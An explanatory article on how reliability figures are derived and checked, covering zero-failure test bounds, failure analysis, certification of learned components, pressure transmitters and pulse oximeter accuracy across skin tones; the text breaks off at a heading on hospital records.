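# How reliability figures for sensors and software are obtained, and why a learned system's inference is hard to certify

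## What a reliability figure says and where it can come from

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Engineers use reliability figures for pressure sensors, brakes, medical monitors and flight software to decide how often to inspect a part, how many spares to fit alongside it, and whether a machine may carry passengers. The methods for obtaining these figures were developed for hardware that wears out and software that programmers write from a specification. Developers now also use learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in a camera image. Some of the older methods also work for learned components, but others depend on things these components lack.

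Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim has meaning only alongside a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. One of their examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that gave wrong information on bereavement fares. A log of outages would not have recorded that failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a looser definition, a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function". This is adequate for general discussion, but a reliability figure also requires a stated period and set of conditions.

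### Rates, times and probabilities

For a device that runs continuously the usual figure is the failure rate, written λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If λ stays constant, so that a unit in its fifth year is no likelier to fail in the next hour than one in its second, the chance that a unit survives t hours is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. A rate of one in a million per hour thus gives an MTBF of a million hours, or about 114 years. Nobody expects a sensor to last that long. The figure describes a population: a plant that runs 1,000 such sensors for a year accumulates 8.76 million unit-hours and should see about nine failures. The constant rate is an assumption too. It leaves out early failures from bad assembly and late ones from wear, and so it fits only the years in between.

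A protective device, such as a valve that must close when pressure rises, is idle most of the time and may fail months before it is needed. The relevant figure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device does not act when needed. If failures occur at rate λ and stay hidden until the next inspection, and technicians inspect every T hours, a failed valve goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, and the probability of failure on demand averages about λT/2. With λ at one in a million per hour and a yearly inspection, that comes to 0.0044, or one demand in about 230. Inspecting the same valve twice a year halves the figure, so it depends on the owner's maintenance as well as on the device.

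These formulas suit random hardware failures, which come from physical wear or breakage and whose rate engineers can estimate from many copies. A systematic failure originates in the specification, design, installation or use, and recurs whenever its conditions recur. Replacing the unit fixes a random failure but not a systematic one, because the new unit has the same fault. For the same reason, running two copies of a program side by side gives no protection against an error in the code they share. Software does not wear out, so all of its own failures are systematic. A program can still have a failure probability, because certain inputs make it fail every time and nobody knows when such an input will arrive. Much the same is true of a trained network whose weights no longer change.

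### Three sources of figures

A manufacturer can calculate a reliability figure before selling any units. Its engineers list the parts, find a failure rate for each, work out how each kind of failure affects the whole device, and add up the rates of the failures that matter. They record this in a table called a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). If ten parts each contribute 50 dangerous failures per billion hours, the device has a dangerous failure rate of 500 per billion hours. The sum is only as accurate as the part rates, which often come from different equipment used in different surroundings. It also covers only random failures, so it leaves out mistakes in the specification.

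Certification adds an assessor, who checks the manufacturer's case against a standard. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each tied to a range of failure probabilities. At SIL 2, the probability that a protective function fails when called on must be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For hardware, the assessor can check how the failure rates of the parts were added up. Software has no such rates, so the standards cover how the developers worked. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, from coding guidelines to unit tests. They summarise the approach as the principle that sufficient rigour in development brings the remaining risk to an acceptable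 level. How much rigour is needed depends on the risk of the function, graded from A to D. The principle does not depend on a measured error rate, so anyone who reads a failure probability into a software certificate is inferring it from how the developers worked.

Users can also measure reliability themselves. Some run their own tests before they accept a system, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is largely meant to help government teams do this independently of the supplier. Others keep field data, which are records of failures and operating hours from equipment in service. Six failures in two million hours make a rate of three per million hours. Unlike the manufacturer's table, field data includes failures nobody foresaw. But a list of incidents yields no rate without a record of exposure, such as miles, task-hours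 or calls to other software, and Pan and colleagues note that operators of AI systems rarely keep one. They use incident reports only to classify causes. Some equipment has a long record with no failures. Engineers call the argument from such a record "proven in use", and its strength can be calculated with simple algebra.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a protective system has met n demands and acted correctly on every one. Let p be its unknown probability of failure on each demand. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance:

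(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under this zero-failure bound, 3,000 demands without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails at most once in a thousand demands. For continuous operation at a constant failure rate λ, the chance of T hours without failure is e^(−λT), and the same step bounds λ at 3/T per hour. The required test time grows in proportion as the claimed failure rate falls. Supporting the flight-control software target of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, far more than is practical.

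The true p may lie anywhere below the bound, including at zero. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6. At the original 95%, a single failure during the run changes it to about 4.7, so the tester then needs about 4,700 demands to make the same claim. A system will probably fail a test that requires 3,000 demands without a failure unless it is much better than the target. One with a failure probability of exactly one in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing, and even a system ten times better will fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs.

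All of this assumes independent trials, an unchanged system, and a test that draws its demands from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. Three thousand consecutive camera frames from one drive down one street amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a network that finds a pedestrian in one frame will nearly always find the same pedestrian in the next. Copies of a system may not fail independently either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which software agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities would make the group look safer than it was.

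Any change to the system puts the old evidence in doubt. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest whatever a new model, prompt, tool or policy may have affected. The effects of a change are hard to confine when the system has a learned component. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Some systems keep learning in service, and the Department of Defense guidebook describes their test results as "only a snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Testers may barely notice the adaptation, and they would have to find out how it affects the vehicle on other brown ground.

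The operational profile deserves the most attention, because it can move a figure a long way while the system stays exactly as it was. Take an image classifier that is right on 99% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones. Where 5% of images are foggy, its accuracy is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 98%

and where half of them are foggy,

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%

The error rate has risen more than fivefold, and a buyer who saw only the first figure would have had no warning. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why learned components are especially prone to this. Training usually minimises the average error over all the data, and the easiest way to do that is to accept more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. When the rare cases become common, the error rate rises. Developers face this problem when they train a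 medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital and then install it where most patients are military veterans or live in rural areas.

Testers can report results for clear and foggy images separately, so that each user can weight them by how often fog occurs locally. This helps, but it leaves fewer test images for each condition. A random test set of 3,000 images with 5% fog contains about 150 foggy ones. If a better classifier got every image right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in a thousand overall but only one in fifty for fog. Testers must also identify a condition before they can report it separately. The guidebook lists factors of weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and friendly forces, and says their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

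### Failure analysis and the learned component

An engineer who cannot sample every condition can try using FMEA to reason about a system from its components. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classes FMEA as a bottom-up analysis, which starts with a component and follows the effects of its failures upwards, in support of a hazard analysis that starts with the whole system. In an FMEA table for an oven, one row might list the temperature probe, an output stuck at its last value as the failure, a faulty connector as the cause, continued heating as the effect, and the failure rate if known. To fill in the table, the analyst needs a finite list of parts and must know the ways each part fails, from physics or old repair records. The analyst also needs a specification of correct output to tell a failure from an ordinary reading.

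A neural network runs on ordinary hardware, so FMEA handles a broken memory chip there as it would in any other system. Salay and colleagues likewise regard a neuron that randomly changes its connections during operation as a conventional fault in the underlying software. FMEA is hard to apply to the network's inference, the step from image to answer, because no weight has a job of its own that an analyst could enter in a table. Salay and colleagues warn that even if someone manages to extract units with distinct functions from a trained model, the structure can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

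Failure modes are no easier to identify. When a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, nothing in it has broken, and every weight has the value that training gave it. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An analyst can add "relies on snow" to the table once someone has discovered it, but could not have predicted it from general knowledge of networks, or used that knowledge to tell how many similar entries are missing.

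Salay and Czarnecki's argument centres on the missing specification. ISO 26262 assumes that developers can state completely what a component must do and then check each stage of the design against that statement. Nobody can write such a statement for recognising a pedestrian. People learn the category partly from examples, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace the specification, because a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set is finite and may not be representative. Training does not count as verification either, since it fits the model to those same examples. According to the National Academies report, data does specify what a learned component should do, but always incompletely, because no one can collect every camera image in combination with every laser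 scan. Safety then depends on the network behaving smoothly between its training examples, which is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the verification and testing in ISO 26262 would still apply to a component that lacks either a specification or an implementation people can read. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification but with a readable implementation, the weighted scores are about half for both verification and testing. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, they are 97% for testing and only 26% for verification, since reviewers can no longer inspect the code or walk through it. The scores reflect their judgement of which methods apply, and losing a method does not imply any particular number of extra failures. They gave no score for a component that lacks both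 a specification and a readable implementation, as most image classifiers do.

In an earlier paper, from 2017, Salay and colleagues in the same research group argued that the existing failure analysis, including the failure table, applies unchanged. They reasoned that a fault in training can only raise the error rate, so it can cause only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software also take that form. Their classification seems right, but a table with the single row "wrong output" gives the designer little to act on. It does not separate the inputs that cause trouble from those that do not, and its rate would have to come from a test, so it would depend on the test's operational profile. Salay and colleagues expect that more training data alone will not bring errors low enough for high-risk functions, and they recommend safeguards around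 the component, such as a second recogniser with a different model and training set.

Smith and colleagues find even that single row too narrow, because a correct output can be dangerous. Their example is a lane-keeping function that accurately locates old lane markings that a road crew has removed. They propose sorting outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers expected them, and using the result alongside FMEA. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA itself, with entries for causes such as mislabelled data, changed document collections and reliance on spurious cues. Both schemes give an analyst a starting point, but they list kinds of cause and kinds of effect, and neither produces the closed list of failures that lets a manufacturer add up failure rates.

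Parts of a specification can still be recovered. Salay and colleagues suggest simple properties, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a program can use to reject false detections. The National Academies report proposes a catalogue of driving or operating scenarios, with a required level of performance and separate test data for each. The list then covers the component's environment instead of its internals, and that environment is fairly predictable for an industrial robot but not for a self-driving car. The report says each component should have a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, but that the detector's error rate depends on whether the novelties in the test resemble those it will meet in use, which nobody can check before deployment. Formal proof is of little help for large vision systems, since the National Academies judged in 2025 that the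 methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use. Verification therefore relies on testing, and the report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

### Reliabilism and the generality problem

The question of which conditions a reliability figure covers has a close counterpart in philosophy. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) contrasts ordinary perception, which mostly yields true beliefs, with wishful thinking, which does not. The believer need not understand the process. Devitt (2020), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies the idea to machines and argues that people can test and trust them despite some ignorance of how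 they reach each decision. But a process belongs to many types at once. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. She has used vision, judged a species by the shape of a leaf, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. These types differ widely in reliability, and Conee and Feldman see no principled way to pick the one that counts. Defenders have replied that psychology or common usage can settle the type, or that every theory of justification has the same trouble. For image classifiers, Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that the range of inputs matters as well as the type of process. A network may do well on the images it usually receives and badly across all possible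 ones. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, a vision model that recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. Buijsman would measure reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand. That is sensible, but fewer test images fall within a narrower range, so the bound of 3/n rises.

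## A pressure transmitter: the manufacturer's failure rate and the operators' records

A pressure transmitter measures the pressure in a pipe or vessel and reports it to a controller as an electric current, normally 4 milliamperes at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top. Refineries and offshore platforms use transmitters in protective functions, where a logic unit closes a valve when the reading passes a limit. Reliability engineers have more information about transmitters than about almost any other device, because a transmitter has a finite list of parts, a technician can check its output against a known pressure, and plants have kept records on similar models for decades. Even so, a manufacturer's published rate of dangerous failures can be a tenth of the rate in operators' records.

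### From the parts list to a failure rate

The manufacturer's figure usually comes from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), an FMEA in which the analyst also works out which faults the device will detect by itself. Engineers at exida, a US company that assesses and certifies safety equipment, developed the technique. *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Grebe and Amkreutz, 2005) applies it to the 1151 transmitter from Rosemount, an Emerson brand.

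They worked from the circuit diagrams. The failure rate of each component came from exida's database, which drew on a telephone-industry handbook, a Siemens handbook and other sources. For each way a component could fail, they worked out the effect on the output current. They classed a failure as dangerous if it froze the reading or shifted it by more than 2% of the measuring span while the current stayed within its normal range, because the logic unit would then take a false reading for a true one. A current far above or below the range is different, since a suitably programmed logic unit recognises it as a fault. Adding up the rates gave these totals, in failures per billion hours:

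| Effect of the failure | Analog version | Smart version |
|---|---|---|
| Current goes too high | 50 | 33 |
| Current goes too low | 53 | 312 |
| Dangerous and undetected | 120 | 115 |
| No effect on the reading | 130 | 101 |
| Self-diagnosis impaired, reading correct | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 353 | 564 |

The smart version has a microprocessor that checks the electronics and sends the current low when it finds a fault. Faults found this way account for 287 of the 312 failures in that row. The extra electronics raise the total failure rate by 60%, but the rate of dangerous undetected failures is slightly lower.

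An FMEDA also shows which parts contribute most to dangerous failures, so an engineer knows which to improve first. In *FMEDA and Proven-in-use Assessment*, Aschenbrenner (2004) analysed a simpler device, a family of proximity sensors made by the German company Pepperl+Fuchs. In one version, ten components account for all 9.6 dangerous failures per billion hours, and one coil accounts for 42% of them.

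Assessors also calculate a safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless or detected. It was 66% for the analog 1151 and 80% for the smart one. Under the rules of the time, failures with no effect on the reading counted as safe, so a designer could raise the score by adding parts whose failure would not affect the reading. Without these no-effect failures, the analog version would score 46%, below the 60% that a simple device needs for use on its own at SIL 2. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excluded them from the calculation.

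The standard also separates simple devices, whose failure modes are all well defined, from complex ones with microcontrollers or programmable logic. Grebe and Amkreutz therefore rated the analog version for use on its own up to SIL 2 and the smart version only up to SIL 1, even though the smart version had a slightly lower rate of dangerous failures. The rule is stricter for complex devices because the analyst's list of failure modes may be incomplete.

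### Proof tests and SIL bands

Engineers call the inspection that looks for hidden faults a proof test. With yearly tests T is 8,760 hours, and λT/2 gives the analog 1151 a probability of failure on demand of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. The manual for a transmitter from ABB, *2600T Series Pressure transmitters*, lists 6.82 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous undetected failures per hour for several models, so

6.82 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 2.99 × 10⁻⁴

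or about one demand in 3,300. The manual requires a proof test only every ten years, and at that interval the probability is ten times higher, about one in 330.

The ABB figure with yearly tests falls within the SIL 3 band, which runs from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, but ABB claims only SIL 2. A band applies to the whole protective function, including the logic unit and the valve, so the transmitter should use only a small part of the allowance. Aschenbrenner, for example, allowed a sensor no more than a tenth of the SIL 2 limit.

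The formula λT/2 assumes that proof tests find every hidden fault. Chalupa (2024), in *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, estimated the share they find in a newer Rosemount transmitter, the 2051. In a simple test, the technician orders the transmitter to send its highest and lowest currents and checks that they arrive. For one version of the 2051, this finds 43% of the dangerous faults that self-diagnosis misses. Adding a calibration at two points of the range raises the share to 81%. However, if the technician calibrates with electrical instruments instead of real pressure, the test misses every fault in the sensing element.

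Suppose each test finds a fraction c of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul every L hours. Then

PFD ≈ c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λL/2

where PFD is the probability of failure on demand. That version of the 2051 has 35 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, so perfect yearly tests would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. With the simple test each year and an overhaul every ten years, the result is 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, six times higher for the same transmitter.

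Chalupa also gives an example of a complete function with a level sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Under idealised assumptions, its probability of failure is 0.0068, which meets SIL 2. With imperfect tests, ordinary maintenance and 25 years of service instead of five, the probability rises to 0.058, which meets only SIL 1. The valve contributes about 95% of that, so a plant may gain very little by buying a better sensor.

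### What operators record

Harvey Dearden (2012), of the firm Time Domain Solutions, compared typical values from vendors' certificates with generic values from field databases. The figures are mean times between dangerous failures, in years:

| Device | Vendor certificate | Field database | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Level transmitter | 140 | 115 | 1.2 |
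| Flow transmitter | 900 | 225 | 4.0 |
| Temperature transmitter | 2,900 | 150 | 19 |
| Remotely operated valve | 200 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Solenoid valve | 200 | 125 | 1.6 |

One dangerous failure in 150 years, with yearly tests, gives a probability of failure on demand of 1/300, or 3.3 × 10⁻³, if self-diagnosis detects none of the failures. That is eleven times the ABB figure and one SIL band worse. But this comparison sets one product against a generic value for many makes and ages of transmitter, and the assumption that self-diagnosis detects nothing is pessimistic. ABB's own rate for all dangerous failures, detected or not, is one in about 346 years, and the generic rate is only 2.3 times as high.

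SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, publishes a handbook that lists undetected failures separately. The latest edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), uses records from 54 oil and gas facilities, mostly offshore, run by seven operators. The records cover more than 3 billion device-hours for equipment above the water. Equipment experts and operating staff reviewed about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand and classified the failures as dangerous and undetected, dangerous but detected, safe, or non-critical.

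For pressure transmitters the handbook gives 1.36 dangerous failures per million hours, of which 0.48 go undetected. The upper 70% confidence limit on the undetected rate is 0.52, so chance explains little of the distance from the manufacturers' figures. With yearly tests:

| Pressure transmitter | Dangerous undetected failures per billion hours | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rosemount 2051, calculated | 35 to 43 | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
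| ABB 2600T, calculated | 68 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rosemount 1151, calculated | 115 to 120 | 5.0 to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Generic, from operators' records | 480 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |

The generic rate is seven times ABB's because operators recorded about four times as many dangerous failures per hour as ABB calculated, and because self-diagnosis missed 35% of those failures, whereas ABB's figures imply 21%.

Operators' records have problems too. Level transmitters in the SINTEF handbook had 57 dangerous undetected failures in 30 million hours, or 1.9 per million hours, but the rate ranged from 1.1 at one facility to 7.2 at another, where it was based on only two failures. Reviewers also had to decide which failures to count. At one facility, they kept two failures of displacer transmitters, which measure level with a float-like body, and removed seven others that were repeats or had a common cause. This work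 is slow. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a pilot in which operators send SINTEF their failure records in a machine-readable format, so that researchers can update the handbook with less manual work.

### Why the figures differ

Hauge (2010), in *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems*, an earlier edition of the SINTEF handbook, observed that manufacturers' rates for dangerous undetected failures are often a tenth of the generic rates or less. He suggested causes including vague boundaries around the device, misclassified failures and optimism about self-diagnosis. He also noted that manufacturers tend to leave out failures from installation, commissioning and operation, such as a wrong parameter setting in a transmitter. Operators' records include these because a plant has to deal with a failed transmitter whatever the cause.

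Many of the omissions from the manufacturer's failure rate are disclosed. ABB warns its customers that the transmitter's self-diagnosis cannot detect faults in the process or the installation. Deposits can block the pipe that leads to the transmitter, gas can collect in it, and hydrogen or abrasive fluids can damage the diaphragm that senses the pressure. Grebe and Amkreutz calculated their rates for clean service, and they tell users to add their own estimate of the rate of blocked pipes. Dearden's list of real causes of failure includes lightning, knocks from scaffolding and people standing on the equipment.

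These failures may account for much of the gap. Dearden, citing SINTEF, puts random hardware failures at 30% to 50% of dangerous undetected failures in sensors and valves. If that share still held in 2021, random hardware failures would account for 140 to 240 of SINTEF's 480 failures per billion hours, which is not far above the 120 that Grebe and Amkreutz calculated. Their analysis may have been roughly right about the electronics but left out most of the failures that occur in a plant. The lower figures for the ABB transmitter and the 2051 would still need another explanation, perhaps better electronics or an overestimate of how many faults self-diagnosis detects.

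More recent FMEDAs do allow for human error on site. Chalupa's rate of 35 assumes good maintenance. It would fall to 29 with perfect maintenance, which exida considers generally impossible. Dearden would add a much larger allowance of one dangerous failure per 300 years, or 380 per billion hours, to the certified rate of any sensor in ordinary surroundings. Even a perfect transmitter would then be rated at no more than 300 years between dangerous failures. His values rest largely on judgement, and he calls them "indicative rather than definitive". But SINTEF's records are hard to reconcile with an allowance as small as Chalupa's.

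exida maintains that a well-calibrated FMEDA agrees with experience. According to exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014), its analyses of several pressure transmitters gave an average of 502 failures per billion hours. Field records from the chemical company Dow gave 496. OREDA, a project in which oil companies pool their failure data, gave 420. exida left the SINTEF handbook out of the comparison because SINTEF counts isolation valves and process connections as part of the transmitter. That is a fair objection, and it accounts for some of the difference in the table above.

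The agreement is of limited value because these rates cover failures of all kinds, while a protective function depends on the dangerous undetected ones. The total rate can be a poor guide to the dangerous undetected rate. The ABB transmitter has nearly three times the total rate of the analog 1151 but little more than half its rate of dangerous undetected failures. Dow's rate is also not an independent check. According to exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 4*, exida's engineers visited a Dow site in the Netherlands, examined how it collected data, and judged the resulting rate useful for calibration as well as comparison. exida also sells FMEDAs, certification and the software that uses the results, so it has a commercial interest in the method's reputation.

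exida is on firmer ground in warning against treating a generic rate as the truth about a particular product. exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5* compares 35 transmitter designs and finds a wide range, with higher rates for some cheap models that lack protective components. A generic figure blurs these differences. FMEDA also lets engineers use past experience to predict the reliability of a new product, since a new transmitter contains the same kinds of resistors and capacitors as older ones. The weights of a newly trained network have no such service history.

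### Returned devices and "proven in use"

A manufacturer could instead count the devices that customers send back. exida's 2014 paper explains why this gives rates that are too low. Manufacturers set aside many returns as "no problem found" or "customer abuse", and they do not know what share of failed units comes back or how many hours the units in the field have run. A plant that replaces a cheap sensor has little reason to send the old one back, particularly after the warranty expires.

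Proven-in-use claims for hardware often rely on such returns. According to Aschenbrenner's 2004 account of IEC 61508, the specification must have stayed the same, and at least ten systems in different applications must have accumulated 100,000 operating hours and a year of service. The supplier or operator must document the versions, the users, the hours and how it records faults. This minimum is weak statistical evidence. By the zero-failure bound, 100,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3 in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence. With yearly tests, a rate of 3 in 100,000 hours gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.13, which is too high even for SIL 1.

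Aschenbrenner used the proximity sensors' service record for another purpose, to argue that systematic failures were unlikely in a product designed without regard to IEC 61508. A related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, then allowed a plant to use one sensor at SIL 2 instead of two. The versions in service had accumulated 35 million to 2.5 billion hours, far more than the required minimum, and customers had returned fewer than 0.3% of the sensors for relevant repairs. At the calculated rate, 2.5 billion hours should produce about 24 dangerous failures, but the manufacturer would hear only of those that customers reported. One version was not yet on the market and had no service record, but its calculated failure rate was the same as that of two established versions because the FMEDA depends on the circuit, not on the service record.

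The draft third edition of IEC 61508-7 includes new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

Kimmerle, Dvorsky and Liess (2025), in *Failure Rates from Data of Field Returns*, try to correct for missing reports. They study electrical parts for automated vehicles, where the acceptable rate is around one failure per billion hours and there may be no returns at all. They calculate an upper confidence limit that accounts for "dark figures", their term for the percentages of parts that nobody can track and failures that nobody reports. If owners report only a fraction q of failures, reports arrive at a rate of qλ. When there are no reported failures, the 95% limit on λ therefore rises from 3/T to 3/(qT), where T is now the total number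 of hours. If owners report one failure in five, the limit is five times higher. The manufacturer still has to estimate q, and if it underestimates how many failures go unreported, it will publish too low a rate.

Kimmerle and colleagues compared failure rates for a welded joint in a car's wiring, obtained from field returns, a handbook and laboratory tests that speed up ageing. The handbook gave the highest rate and the laboratory tests the lowest. They recommend using several methods and adopting the highest result, which is sensible when the methods have different weaknesses. But their calculation covers only random failures and relies on good quality management to prevent systematic ones.

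### Two sensors instead of one

A plant that needs a lower probability of failure can install two transmitters and act when either reads high pressure. If they failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t after a test would be about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval T between tests. With SINTEF's rate for pressure transmitters and yearly tests, this average is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 350 times lower than for one transmitter.

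Real transmitters share pipework, weather and technicians. Engineers therefore estimate a common-cause factor, β, the fraction of one sensor's failures that also disable the other. Ottermo and colleagues give a β of 0.10 for level transmitters. If the same value applies to pressure transmitters, common causes add

0.10 × 2.1 × 10⁻³ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴

which is about 35 times the independent contribution. The second transmitter then improves the figure about tenfold instead of 350-fold, and buying better transmitters will help only so far as it also reduces the failures they share.

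SINTEF's β values come from a review of some 12,000 maintenance notifications, described in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015). The 2021 handbook adjusts β for other arrangements. With three transmitters, any one of which can close the valve, the common-cause contribution is half that of a pair. Many plants instead require two of the three to agree, so that a single false alarm does not stop production. The common-cause contribution is then twice that of a pair, about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, because any two transmitters that fail together disable the function.

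## A pulse oximeter: laboratory accuracy and readings from patients

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually for a fingertip, that estimates the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. This estimate is called SpO₂. Hospitals use it to decide who needs extra oxygen, and during the covid-19 pandemic the English health service gave cheap oximeters to patients at home. Finding the true share, the arterial oxygen saturation (SaO₂), requires a laboratory to analyse a blood sample with an instrument called a co-oximeter. Manufacturers of pressure transmitters publish failure rates, but the main published figure for an oximeter is its accuracy, the typical size of the error when the device is working properly.

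### From two colours of light to a percentage

The clip shines light through the finger at two wavelengths, which *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* gives as 660 nanometres (red) and 940 (infrared). Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and slightly less infrared. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but by a nearly constant amount, whereas the arteries swell with each heartbeat and so produce a small pulse in the signal. The device divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part, and then divides the red result by the infrared one:

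R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

The less oxygen the blood carries, the larger R becomes. Physics alone does not give a precise conversion from R to a percentage, because light scatters in tissue. Manufacturers therefore measure R in volunteers whose saturation they know from blood samples, and fit a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is

SpO₂ ≈ 110 − 25R

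so that an R of 0.8 gives a reading of 90%. The curve is a very small learned component, with one input and one output. An engineer can draw it on a sheet of paper and check every value, which nobody can do for an image classifier. But the device knows nothing about the wearer except R. If two people with the same saturation produce different values of R, the curve can be right for at most one of them, and the choice of volunteers determines which.

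Skin pigment would cancel out if each diode in an oximeter emitted a single wavelength, because it would weaken the pulsing and steady parts of each signal by the same proportion. But the diodes emit a band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that reaches the blood therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of the band affected the size of the error. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in saturation.

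Suppose pigment lowers R by 5%. On the approximate curve, the reading is then too high by an amount that grows as true saturation falls, from 0.6 percentage points at 97.5% to one point at 90% and two points at 70%.

### The manufacturer's accuracy figure

Oximeters for medical use in the United States come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, describes the laboratory study that produces the accuracy figure. Healthy adults breathe gas with less oxygen than air, so that their saturation falls, in some cases to 70%. Technicians draw arterial blood at intervals and pair each result with the oximeter's reading at that moment. They then calculate the accuracy root mean square:

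Arms = √(mean of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)²) = √(bias² + spread²)

where the bias is the average error and the spread is the standard deviation of the errors around it. The FDA's recommended limit is 3%, meaning three percentage points of saturation. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a device at the limit is wrong by more than three points in about a third of readings and by more than six in about one in twenty. Some manufacturers do better. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a figure of 1.6% across diverse skin tones.

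Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* that the current international standard requires observations from only ten volunteers and has no requirement about skin tone. Repeated readings from one finger, like successive camera frames, are not independent trials.

An accuracy figure is also not a probability of failure, because it does not define a failure. For a monitor that should warn at 92% or below, a sensible definition is a reading above 92% in a patient whose saturation is dangerously low. The chance of such a reading is a probability of failure on demand, where each such patient is a demand. Devices with nearly the same Arms can differ greatly in this probability.

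Take an oximeter whose errors have a spread of two points in everyone. Nine-tenths of the readings come from group A, for which the bias is zero. The rest come from group B, for which the oximeter reads two points too high on average. Then

Group A: Arms = √(0² + 2²) = 2.0

Group B: Arms = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

Everyone: Arms = √(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8) ≈ 2.1

All three figures are below 3%. For patients in group A with a true saturation of 88%, the monitor gives no warning if the random error exceeds four points, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. For patients in group B with the same saturation, the error only has to exceed two points, which happens 16% of the time. The monitor therefore misses these patients about seven times as often in group B, but including group B raises the overall Arms only from 2.0 to 2.1.

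Separate figures for each group may not reveal the problem either. If the oximeter reads one point too low in group A and one point too high in group B, both groups have an Arms of 2.2, because squaring removes the sign of the error. At a true saturation of 90%, the monitor would miss 7% of patients in group A and 31% in group B.

### Hospital records

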